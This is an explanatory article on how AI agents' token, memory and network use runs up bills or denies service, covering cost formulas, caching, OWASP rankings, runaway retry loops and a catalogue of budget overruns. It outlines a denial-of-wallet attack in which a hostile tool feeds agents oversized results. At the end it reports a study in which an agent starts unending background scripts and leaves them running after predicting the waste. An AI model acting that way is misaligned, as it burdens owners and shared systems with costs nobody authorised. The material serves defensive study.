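# How AI agents' use of compute, storage and networks imposes costs or denies service

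## What agents consume, and who bears the cost

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A program, the host, gives the model a task and a set of tools. The model picks an action, the host carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished or something stops the run. A tool call is an action that needs outside software, such as a search, a shell command or a paid service. Companies and private users give agents work such as fixing software, gathering information from the web and answering customers.

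Each turn of this loop uses computing resources. A chatbot uses them too, but a person normally reads each answer before typing the next question, so reading speed limits consumption. An agent can work for hours on a single instruction without waiting for a person. Its activity can run up a bill for its owner, slow down a machine that other people share, or add load to a web server run by someone with no connection to the owner. All of this can happen without an attacker, although an attacker can make it worse.

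### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop's checkout page crashes when the basket holds a discounted item. A run might go like this:

| Step | What happens | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The model asks for the bug report and several source files | Model tokens |
| Looking up | The agent searches for the error message and opens a library's documentation | A paid search service, network requests, tokens for the pages it reads |
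| Reproducing | The host installs the project's packages and starts the shop on a test machine | Network capacity, disk space, memory, processor time |
| Editing | The model writes a correction | Model tokens |
| Testing | The host runs the test suite, often several times, and returns the log to the model | Processor time, memory, disk space for logs, more tokens |
| Submitting | The agent uploads the change, which sets off automatic checks on a code-hosting service | Network requests, processor time on another company's machines |

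Providers bill for model use by the token, a unit of text about as long as a word or part of one. They usually charge different prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The token cost of a run is the sum, over all its model calls, of input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used this method and providers' list prices to calculate the cost of test sessions of tool-calling agents. The most expensive session without an attacker cost $0.025. Searching a large codebase can take many more calls than a short test task. The token bill also tends to grow faster than the number of steps, because the host normally resends the earlier messages and results with each call.

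That sum covers only the text in the table, and no single meter shows the full cost of the bug fix. If the agent works on the developer's own laptop, running the test suite uses some electricity and slows the laptop for a while. If it works on a rented cloud machine, the same tests appear on a second bill, from a different company, and the search service may send a third.

The host keeps the running total of tokens and money, so the model can't see it either. Zhang and colleagues call this problem local cost blindness. The model chooses its next tool based on the state of the task. Unless the host puts the total into the context (all the text it sends to the model in one call), the model will favour whatever looks like progress, which may include a tenth run of the full test suite.

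### Who bears the cost

Four parties can bear the cost: the agent's owner, the model provider, other users of the same system, and the outside sites the agent contacts.

An agent's owner is the person or organisation whose account it runs on. Under metered billing, the owner pays first. For example, if an agent retries a broken tool all night, the owner finds a charge in the morning for a task that has made no progress.

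The model provider, the company that runs the model, earns income from metered use. Under a flat monthly subscription, extra use adds to the provider's costs but not its income. A customer who keeps several agents working day and night pays the same as one who asks a few questions a day, but uses far more of the provider's chips and electricity. Many firms buy tokens by the unit and offer their own customers a free or fixed-price assistant, so they are providers to those customers but are billed as owners by the company that supplies the tokens.

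Agents can slow down work for people who share a computer or an account with them. If an agent starts 64 test jobs at once on a university server with 64 processor cores, everyone else has to wait, and the delay doesn't appear on any bill. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at the firm Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that an agent caught in a loop can use up an organisation's allowance with an online service and degrade that service for everyone else.

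The operators of outside sites have no contract with the agent's owner and usually no way to bill the owner. The documentation site in the bug-fix example has to answer the agent's requests, and its operator pays for the bandwidth. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, describes a similar charge in its entry on *unrestricted resource consumption*. A company lets clients download large files and uses a cache, a store of ready copies, to limit bandwidth use. The cache holds only files of up to 15 gigabytes. When an update increases one file to 18 gigabytes, the new version is not cached, all the clients download it at once, and the company's monthly bill rises from about $13 to $8,000. The clients are ordinary programs doing what the company allowed, and agents that download data for their owners can produce the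 same charge.

### Denial of service and denial of wallet

Security researchers use the term "denial of service" for making a system unavailable or too slow for legitimate users by exhausting something it needs. The classic method is to flood a server with requests until it runs out of memory or connections. They use "denial of wallet" for making a victim pay for unwanted metered use, whether or not the service stays up.

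*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) formalised the term in its title for serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's code on demand and charges for what it runs. Kelly and colleagues defined the attack as forced financial exhaustion. It works because serverless platforms add capacity as demand grows. A flood of requests that would bring down a single fixed server instead makes the platform start more copies of the code, answer every request and charge the customer for all of them. They argued that the attack can therefore evade defences built against denial of service. Their later conference poster, *Denial of Wallet Preemptive Defence*, lists forms of the attack that predate the name, such as click fraud and "economic denial of sustainability".

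Zhang and colleagues applied the term to agents. In their version of the attack, the attacker controls one remote tool that the agent already uses, and doesn't need the victim's password or access to the victim's machine. The tool returns large but plausible results, and the victim pays for the model to process them repeatedly.

*A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes denial of service, which disrupts availability, from denial of wallet, which raises costs but leaves the service running. When an agent has a spending limit, denial of wallet can also deny service, because a run that exhausts its budget stops before the task is finished. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about session budgets. The attacked sessions they priced cost up to $3.40, and 51 of the 69 cost more than $0.10. A hard cap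 of $0.10 would have limited the owner's loss in each of those 51 sessions to about ten cents, but the owner would also have lost the result of the task.

A spending cap is worthwhile for most owners because an interrupted task is a smaller loss than an open-ended bill, but this depends on how much the cap covers. If a company sets one monthly limit for a whole department, a single runaway agent can use it up in the first week and leave everyone in the department without service until someone raises it. An attacker can then halt the department's work by misleading just one agent.

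### Why counting requests misses agents

The usual defence against a flood of requests is a rate limit, which restricts how many a client may make in a given time. It works well when requests use similar amounts of resources, as with ordinary web pages, because the count is then a fair measure of the load. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warns that counting requests gives little protection when individual requests use a lot of resources.

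The number of requests is an especially poor measure of what agents consume, because one request can start a long task. Suppose a service allows each customer 60 requests a minute. A customer who sends 61 short questions in a minute gets an error message. Another customer sends one request, asking an agent to update every outdated package in a project and repair whatever breaks, and the agent works for three hours. The second customer has used one sixtieth of the allowance for a single minute. According to Cohen, one user request leads to dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated model calls, queries to outside services, running code and starting new cloud machines.

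A limit on model calls helps only in part. It counts each turn of the agent's loop, but it treats a call with 500 tokens of context the same as one with 500,000, and it misses work done between calls, such as running a test suite. Cohen recommends limits on the resources a run uses, such as budgets for each user and session, caps on steps and tool calls, and timeouts. Rate limits are still useful against simple floods of requests.

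### From "model denial of service" to "unbounded consumption"

OWASP's list for applications built on language models shows how the security profession's view of the problem has changed. In the 2023 edition, the problem ranked fourth, under the name Model Denial of Service. That entry, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM04*, describes an attacker who makes a model consume an exceptional amount of resources, which degrades service for the attacker and other users. It also lists high costs as a possible effect.

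Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes how OWASP widened the entry for the 2025 edition to include denial of wallet. OWASP renamed it Unbounded Consumption and placed it tenth and last. A Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, lists attack scenarios including oversized inputs that crash a system, repeated requests that shut out legitimate users, and heavy use that leaves a service provider with unsustainable costs. In another scenario, someone queries a model at length and trains an imitation on the answers. This is more intellectual property theft than resource exhaustion, but it has stayed in the category since.

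The entry rose to sixth in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which is dated 3 August, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP now centres the entry on cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading on a Taiwanese technology forum, adds that OWASP singles out tool protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, because they can turn one request into a chain of further operations. OWASP now considers limits on the number of requests insufficient by themselves and asks for controls that take account of tokens, as well as spending caps.

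A diagram in the 2026 edition places the ten risks on three rings. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) reports that the centre shows three final impacts: overconsumption of resources, leaks of confidential data, and misinformation. The middle ring contains risks that amplify an attack, including "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The outer ring contains entry points for attacks, such as prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions).

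The rise from tenth to sixth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking method changed. Earlier editions used only practitioners' votes. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leaders as saying that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of people who do the work.

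Help Net Security attributes unbounded consumption's four-place rise to the vote, in which practitioners gave more weight than before to the exhaustion of resources and money. Misinformation, by contrast, climbed because the incident records ranked it far above where voters had put it. Unbounded consumption gained one of its four places because improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth. The new rank is therefore good evidence that people who build and defend these systems worry more about consumption than they did, but little evidence of how often consumption goes wrong.

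Incident counts would not settle that question either. Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten on incidents alone, and OWASP attributes this to defenders' efforts to block it. Overspending is probably underreported, because a company whose agent wastes a few thousand dollars overnight has little reason to tell a public vulnerability database.

The list covers the model only as a component inside an application. Once a model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere, OWASP assigns the risk to a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. The entry on unbounded consumption refers readers to the agentic list. The bug-fixing agent falls under both lists because its model runs up token charges and its actions fill disks and send requests to other people's servers.

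## How the cost of an agent run grows

An agent's token bill grows faster than its number of steps because a language model keeps no memory between calls and has to process the earlier messages and results again on each call. Zhang and colleagues point out that the owner can pay for this reprocessing even when the conversation is stored by the provider rather than the host.

### The input formula

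Suppose an agent starts with a context of P tokens, containing its instructions, the task and descriptions of its tools, and each tool call adds a result of T tokens. The first model call then has P tokens of input, the second has P + T, the third has P + 2T, and call number n has P + (n − 1)T. Over N calls this adds up to:

Total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The first term counts the starting context, which the model reads once in each of the N calls. The second counts the tool results. The first call includes no results, the second includes one and the last includes N − 1, so the model reads results 0 + 1 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2 times in total. This term grows roughly with the square of N, so doubling the number of calls in a long run makes the term about four times as large.

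This formula, from Zhang and colleagues, leaves out the model's own messages. Hosts usually resend those too, so a closer estimate would count them in T. The formula also holds only while the history fits in the context window, the most text a model accepts in one call.

Here is the result for a starting context of 5,000 tokens and tool results of 2,000 tokens each:

| | 10 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
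| Starting context | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Tool results | 90,000 | 2,450,000 |
| Total input tokens | 140,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Cost at $8 per million | $1.12 | $21.60 |

A run with five times as many calls uses about nineteen times as much input. The price is the standard input rate in November 2026 from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model.

Real tool results vary widely in size, and a result adds more input the earlier it arrives. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000. If the agent opens such a paper in the first of fifty calls, the model reads it 49 times, compared with once if the agent opens it in the second-to-last call. Those 49 readings add 6.1 million tokens, more than twice the input of the whole example run.

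Tools also add tokens even when the agent doesn't use them, because their descriptions are part of P. Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to each request, or about 330,000 over fifty calls.

### Discounts for cached input

Prompt caching makes long runs much cheaper. Providers can store the work of processing a text and reuse it when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text into a cache that lasts five minutes, or twice the input price for one that lasts an hour. On most of its models, reading from the cache costs 10% of the input price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the cost of reusing processed text by 75% when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5.2 keeps the lower ratio of cache-read price to input price, and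 charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. In September 2026, OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra were $10 per million tokens of ordinary input, $12.50 for cache writes and $1 for cached input.

In the fifty-call run, the host writes 103,000 distinct tokens to the cache once each, and the model reads the other 2,597,000 from it. The table is based on the assumptions that the cache never expires during the run and that Anthropic's usual price for cache writes also applies to Fable 5.2.

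| Input cost of the example run | 10 calls | 50 calls | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $1.12 | $21.60 | 19 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with caching | $0.25 | $1.55 | 6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $1.40 | $27.00 | 19 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, with caching | $0.40 | $3.88 | 10 times |

Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the number of calls. At Fable 5.2's prices, the reads in this example cost as much as the writes at about 100 calls, and more after that.

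An agent can also lose the cache discount by waiting. If a test suite takes six minutes and the cache lasts five, the host has to write the history to the cache again. For a context of 100,000 tokens, that costs $1.00, compared with $0.02 for reading it from the cache.

Some providers also charge more for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the price of input and cached text doubles for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. The example run's prompts would reach that size at the 135th call. Anthropic's recent models have the same per-token rate for prompts of any length up to a million tokens.

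### Shortening the history

A host can also summarise or drop old results. If it keeps only the latest five, the fifty-call run uses 720,000 input tokens instead of 2.7 million, and each further call adds the same number of tokens as the one before.

The saving in money can be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with two providers under different policies for handling history, and accounted for cache discounts. Keeping the raw history raised the average cost of a session by 21% with one provider and 36% with the other. Deleting it left the agents unable to complete 10 of the 12 tasks that depended on earlier results.

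Shortening the history can even raise the bill, because a cache matches text from the beginning of the prompt. When the host deletes the oldest result, everything after it no longer matches the cache, and the provider has to process that text again. In the example, dropping one old result at every call would bring the input cost to about $3.70 at Fable 5.2's prices, compared with $1.55 for leaving the history alone. A host can avoid most of this extra cost by shortening the history rarely and in large steps.

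The agent may also need content that the host removed. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' token spending measures, cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output. The billed cost rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Output, hidden reasoning and sub-agents

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model generates them one at a time. On Fable 5.2, they cost $40 per million, five times the input price and 200 times the price of a cache read.

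The owner may never see much of this output. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for it as output even when they hide it. Suppose each of the fifty calls produces 300 visible tokens and 3,000 hidden ones. Over the whole run, the visible output costs $0.60 and the hidden reasoning costs $6.00, about four times the cost of the cached input.

Hidden reasoning also makes it hard to calculate a call's maximum cost in advance. A host can normally do this by setting a limit on output tokens and multiplying it by the price per token. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) warns that this fails for reasoning models because the limit doesn't cover hidden tokens. Khan's own spending cap can't guarantee its limit for these models either, so he treats it as a second layer behind the provider's settings for how much a model reasons.

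Many agents also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are copies of the loop with their own contexts, and this can reduce the cost. Five sub-agents that make ten calls each use 700,000 input tokens, about a quarter of what one agent uses for fifty calls, because no sub-agent's context includes the others' results. The saving shrinks if they all read the same files, and the lead agent also uses tokens to read their reports.

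Sub-agents can also multiply spending, because a host can start many at once. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds, or even more than a thousand. A thousand sub-agents that each made fifty calls of the example's size would use 2.7 billion input tokens. Those tokens would cost about $1,550 with caching and $21,600 without it, excluding the cost of output.

### What coding agents use in practice

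Most measurements come from coding agents, because software tasks have tests that show whether the agent succeeded. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Each model attempted each problem four times, using the open-source agent program OpenHands. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-answer reasoning problem.

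For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, cache reads were the largest item in every phase of the work, in both dollars and tokens. In the single run traced call by call, the cost of these reads rose steadily, and costs spiked when the agent opened a file, ran tests or wrote something long.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a different split with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, and the cache supplied 96.3% of the input. Smékal cautions that these shares depend on the price list and on how often the cache works. Those two factors probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. A token count is a poor guide to cost unless it separates the types of token.

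The cost of a run also depends on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. The gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so it doesn't come from some models attempting harder work. All eight date from 2025, and newer models may rank differently.

The agent program around the model also affects the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs, with the model, feature and review standard held constant. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) found large differences in cost between programming languages on problems of matched difficulty. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile. They also kept revising solutions that had already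 passed the tests.

### The same task, run again

The same task can cost a different amount each time an agent runs it. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much in the worst cases. Costs also varied more from run to run on tasks with a high average cost.

Smékal studied repetition more closely, but on only five problems from the same benchmark. He described each problem in twelve ways and ran each description fifteen times at each of three levels of the model's thinking effort, for 2,700 runs in total. Repeats of an identical setting had a typical spread of 1.34, meaning that about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. This spread is close to the average in the larger study. At that spread, the most expensive of four runs should typically cost about 1.8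 times as much as the cheapest.

Rewording the task changed the average cost but not the spread. Shortening a full specification to a short user story raised the cost by about 30% overall, with increases ranging from 13% on one task to 115% on another. Thinking effort had a larger effect. The typical run cost $0.117 at the lowest setting and $0.561 at the highest, and the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the cost. Smékal found no way to make spending more predictable except by reducing it.

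### Whether spending more helps

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on each problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Agents generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on the problems that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

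A larger budget can still be worth paying for. A run that goes wrong lasts longer and costs more, so failure can cause the high spending. Smékal's study tested the effect of a larger budget more directly. He first stopped every run at 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. When he reran those cases with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished successfully.

Extra tokens seem to help when an agent is making progress and needs more steps, but seem to be wasted when it is rereading the same files. The token count doesn't show which is happening.

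### Predicting the bill

Human estimates of difficulty are of limited use for predicting cost. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues found that these estimates correlate only modestly with token use, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rankings match perfectly. About one in nine of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

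The models did little better at predicting their own use. Before the real run, each agent could inspect the code and run tests but not fix anything, and then had to estimate its token use. The correlation between estimates and actual use was at most 0.39. All the models tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens, where estimates stayed small even when actual use ran into the millions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

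Running a task once predicted its cost better than asking the model did. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with the wording and the thinking effort, then predicted the cost of the fifth. Without running the new task, the typical error was 161%. A single run at low effort, which cost eleven cents, reduced the error to 36%. Ten such runs reduced it only to 25%. The method suits an owner who plans to repeat a task or is considering a more expensive setting. It is less useful for a one-off job, because the trial run may already have finished it. The evidence covers only five tasks and one model.

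### Processor time and memory

Token counts leave out the work that tools do on the host's machine. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded processor and memory use every second during 144 runs of real software tasks. The runs used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a computer with 24 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The model ran in the cloud for 33 runs and on the same computer for the other 111.

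The agents used little processor time, averaging 13% of a single core with the cloud model and 8% with the local one. Memory was the scarcer resource. The agent program held steady at about 185 megabytes, but tests and package installations pushed the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, and sometimes to 4 gigabytes, typically for one or two seconds. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes and averaged 264, a ratio of 15.4. The true peaks may have been higher, because one reading per second can miss the top of such a short burst.

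These peaks determine how many agents can share a machine. If the operator reserves 2 to 4 gigabytes for each agent, a machine with 128 gigabytes can hold 32 to 64 agents, and its processors stay mostly idle. If the operator reserves only the 185-megabyte baseline, almost 700 fit, but the machine runs out of memory when enough of them run their tests at the same time. The peak can also affect the bill. OpenAI rents containers, closed-off environments where agents can run code, for $0.03 per 20 minutes with 1 gigabyte of memory and $0.12 with 4. A task that needs 4 gigabytes for only two seconds therefore costs four times as much for the whole session as one that never needs more than 1.

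Linux can limit the memory of a group of programs using control groups (cgroups). Operators usually set one limit for a whole container, which works poorly for agents because their memory use comes in bursts. If the limit is set at peak use, over 90% of the reserved memory is unused most of the time. If it is set near average use, the operating system kills programs during a burst, and the agent can lose accumulated context that its owner has already paid for. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that gives each tool call its own control group and lets the agent declare what it expects to need. In an early test with several agents competing for memory, the controller reduced the slowest response times of high-priority work by 29%.

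An agent's memory use depends on which commands it runs. A typical Git operation needed about 13.5 megabytes, while a heavy test run needed over 500. The number of conversation rounds in a run was related to how long it took, but hardly at all to its peak memory (a correlation below 0.11), so a forecast of the token bill wouldn't help to set memory limits.

### Why the average run is a poor forecast

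The input formula explains part of the problem. Suppose nine runs take ten calls each and a tenth takes fifty. The average length is 14 calls, and a run of that length uses 252,000 input tokens. But the ten runs actually average 396,000 input tokens, because the long run uses more than two thirds of the total. A spending estimate based on the average number of calls will therefore be too low.

Rarer and longer runs have a stronger effect. If 99 runs take ten calls each and one takes 300, the long run uses 91.2 million input tokens, over six times as many as the other 99 combined. Caching narrows the gap, but at Fable 5.2's prices the long run still costs about $24, almost as much as the others combined.

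Ordinary variation between repeats doesn't explain the most expensive runs. Bai and colleagues observed a 30-fold gap in cost between two runs of the same task, which would practically never occur if costs always varied by Smékal's factor of 1.34. Something probably went wrong in the most expensive runs, such as the agent returning to the same files over and over. A small trial is likely to miss these runs. Smékal stopped every run at 120 turns or $4, and a trial with such a limit can't show how much the runs it cut off would have cost.

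Even for well-behaved runs, he had to multiply the forecast made after one trial run by 1.9 for it to cover the typical cost of 90% of the settings he tested. For an agent that runs without a limit, no multiple of the average gives a safe upper bound. The owner needs either records of the longest runs, including failed ones, or a limit that stops a run at a known cost.

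## Runaway loops, background processes and stored data

An agent's loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or the host stops it. If the model keeps generating steps and the host has no working limit, the run continues until someone notices it or an account runs out of money. Either an unchanging error message or a polite reply from another agent is enough to cause this.

### Loops with no working limit

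Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this failure an infinite agentic loop, which they define as a path through a program that keeps leading back to model calls, tool calls or other agents, with no effective limit on the number of repeats. They wrote a scanner that looks for such paths in source code without running it, and applied it to 6,549 public Python agent projects. The scanner reported 74 possible loops. Two of the researchers inspected each one, and the team confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

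Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. A project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If the answer is malformed, the program discards the error and asks again, with no counter, timeout or budget to end the attempts. An assistant template from the chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar flaw. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again with the longer history.

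Retrying works only when the cause of a failure is temporary, such as a dropped connection. An agent that lacks permission to open a file will fail on every attempt until it gets that permission. Each failed attempt also adds its error message to the context, so later attempts use more compute than earlier ones.

In another 16 cases, the loop continued for as long as the model kept calling tools. The open-source platform Bisheng, for instance, let a model search the web repeatedly and added every exchange to the history. The model normally stops once it has enough information, but nothing guarantees that it will.

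Fourteen cases were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. A program that calls a model whenever a message arrives will always produce a reply, and the other program treats that reply as a new message, so even "thanks, that's everything" can start another round.

Delegation can make a run longer and also multiply the number of agents in it. Suppose an agent divides its task among five sub-agents, each of those divides its share among five more, and each of the resulting 25 does the same. The run then has 156 agents. If the host limits each agent to 20 steps, together they can take 3,120 steps without any agent exceeding its limit.

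The popular frameworks for building agents include limits on steps or turns, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, set them to values that have no effect, or attach them to the wrong part of the program. In a typical mistake, one agent writes a draft and a second agent checks it. The developer limits the writer to ten turns per draft but doesn't limit how often the checker can send a draft back, so the cycle can go on forever even though the writer always stays within its limit.

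The 47 affected projects are about 0.7% of those scanned. The share of projects with an unlimited loop is probably higher, because the scanner handles only eight frameworks and misses loops that aren't visible in the code. The share whose loops have run away may be much lower, since a program without a retry limit behaves normally until the model keeps giving bad answers. The scan counted missing safeguards, so it can't show how often their absence cost anyone money.

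### Loops that look like work

A loop can also consist of steps that each look reasonable. Hou and colleagues left out such loops because nothing in the source code distinguishes them from long but useful runs.

Several users of coding agents have described such loops, and two of the accounts involve compaction, in which the host replaces a conversation's history with a summary as it approaches the limit of the context window. *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes what happened when a user asked Codex, the company's coding agent, for a fairly small change. Codex repeatedly announced the fixes it was going to make and then compacted its history. This went on for nine hours and used up the user's weekly allowance.

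The user noticed that Codex sometimes returned to issues it had already dealt with. This could happen if the summary left out the finished work, because the model would start the same changes again. Compaction also prevents any safeguard based on context size from detecting the loop, since the context shrinks each time.

Another post on the forum, *GPT-5.6*, describes a session on 29 July with 25,000 calls, 76 restarts and no result. The user had completed larger jobs earlier that month and suspected the Codex program rather than the workload. On Google's forum, *Infinity request loop* reports that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, kept reading and processing the same files until the user's credits ran out. The loop occurred with both Gemini and Claude models, so Antigravity is a more likely cause than either model.

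These are individual complaints, and none of them establishes a cause. The two Codex users used up their usage allowances, so they lost access to the service for a time instead of receiving a large bill. With metered billing and no cap, a user would have paid for every call in nine hours of the same behaviour.

### A catalogue of budget overruns

The largest collection of such accounts is a catalogue that Khan compiled from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, covering 2023 to April 2026. Of its 110 entries, 63 are confirmed overruns that users reported. The other 47 are supporting evidence: 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a gap in cost control, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

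Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight groups by mechanism:

| Group | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growth of the context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 | 5 |
| Missing or broken budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently ignores | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

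One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days when the program went into a compaction loop. A later report of the same fault refers to at least ten other reports, filed between August and December 2025. The largest single loss in the catalogue was about $2,150, which a user of the open-source assistant Danswer spent unintentionally.

Poor visibility means the owner can't see the spending in time or can't trust the figures. Four reports about the framework Pydantic AI describe usage data that was missing or wrong. A host that relies on such data to enforce a budget will let the agent continue after the budget is spent.

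The most extreme case of context growth came from Mastra, another framework, which uses a second model to observe an agent's work and take notes. This observer was meant to keep the agent's memory manageable, but it became the main expense. During runs with many tool calls, a single call to it could reach 2 million tokens, which would cost $16 at $8 per million.

A budget feature can be of little use if it doesn't do what users need. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can stop a run after a set number of turns, but users wanted the run to finish gracefully and hand over its work so far. A maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

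A common problem in the delegation group is that several sub-agents check a shared budget at the same moment. Suppose $1 is left and two sub-agents are each about to make a call that costs $0.80. Both check the balance before either has recorded its spending, and each correctly finds enough for its own call, so both go ahead and together they spend $1.60.

The two smallest groups contain simple faults with large effects. One user tried to turn off automatic retries after a timeout, but the software ignored the setting. In another case, a program inserted an image into the prompt as text, which took up 254,201 tokens, about 31 times what the context could hold.

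### What the catalogue can support

The catalogue does not measure how often failures occur. Khan chose projects that already had a cost limit or a complaint about runaway spending, and searched their issue trackers for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". He left out projects with fewer than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and closed products such as Cursor have no public tracker. Yearly entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people using agents also grew, so Khan draws no conclusion from the increase.

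To check whether his search terms had produced the pattern, he also examined 20 popular agent projects selected without regard to cost. He found qualifying reports in 12 of them. Only one person classified these reports, in many cases from just a title and first comment. The result supports only the claim that the same problems recur in projects chosen for other reasons.

The group sizes are less reliable than they look in the table. Two raters agreed well on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an open bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored only 0.44 when sorting entries into the eight groups. The only two groups they could identify reliably were poor visibility and media inputs. The others were harder because an entry could fit more than one group. For example, the ignored retry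 setting fits equally well among the retry loops.

Retry loops may still be the most common type of accident. They also came first in the scan by Hou and colleagues, which looked at source code rather than complaints, but they led tool-call loops there by only one case.

Khan also observes that every fix in the catalogue came after a user had lost money. The Claude Code fault took two days to repair, and the developers of another framework, CrewAI, merged a fix one day after a report. Quick repairs like these don't protect the first person affected. The catalogue is little evidence of how often safeguards work, because a list of overruns is unlikely to include those that were prevented.

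### Nine days of conversation

Issue reports rarely record what an agent did in the hours before its owner noticed a problem. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents' behavior directly in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents around the clock, and gave each a virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

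One group of tests began with a false alarm. Some of the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop. The person giving the instructions did not own the agents, but made requests that any colleague might make.

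In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash found one recently changed file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped when it concluded that the files were stable.

For the second attempt, the researcher made the task circular. Ash had to write the time of its latest check into a file and also monitor that file for changes, so each check altered what it was checking. Ash wrote two scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and announced "Setup Complete!" Ash didn't get caught in a loop of model calls, but neither script had a condition that would end it.

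The researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, conflicts between the scripts and difficulty shutting them down. It then offered to build a version that could handle more files and left the two scripts running.

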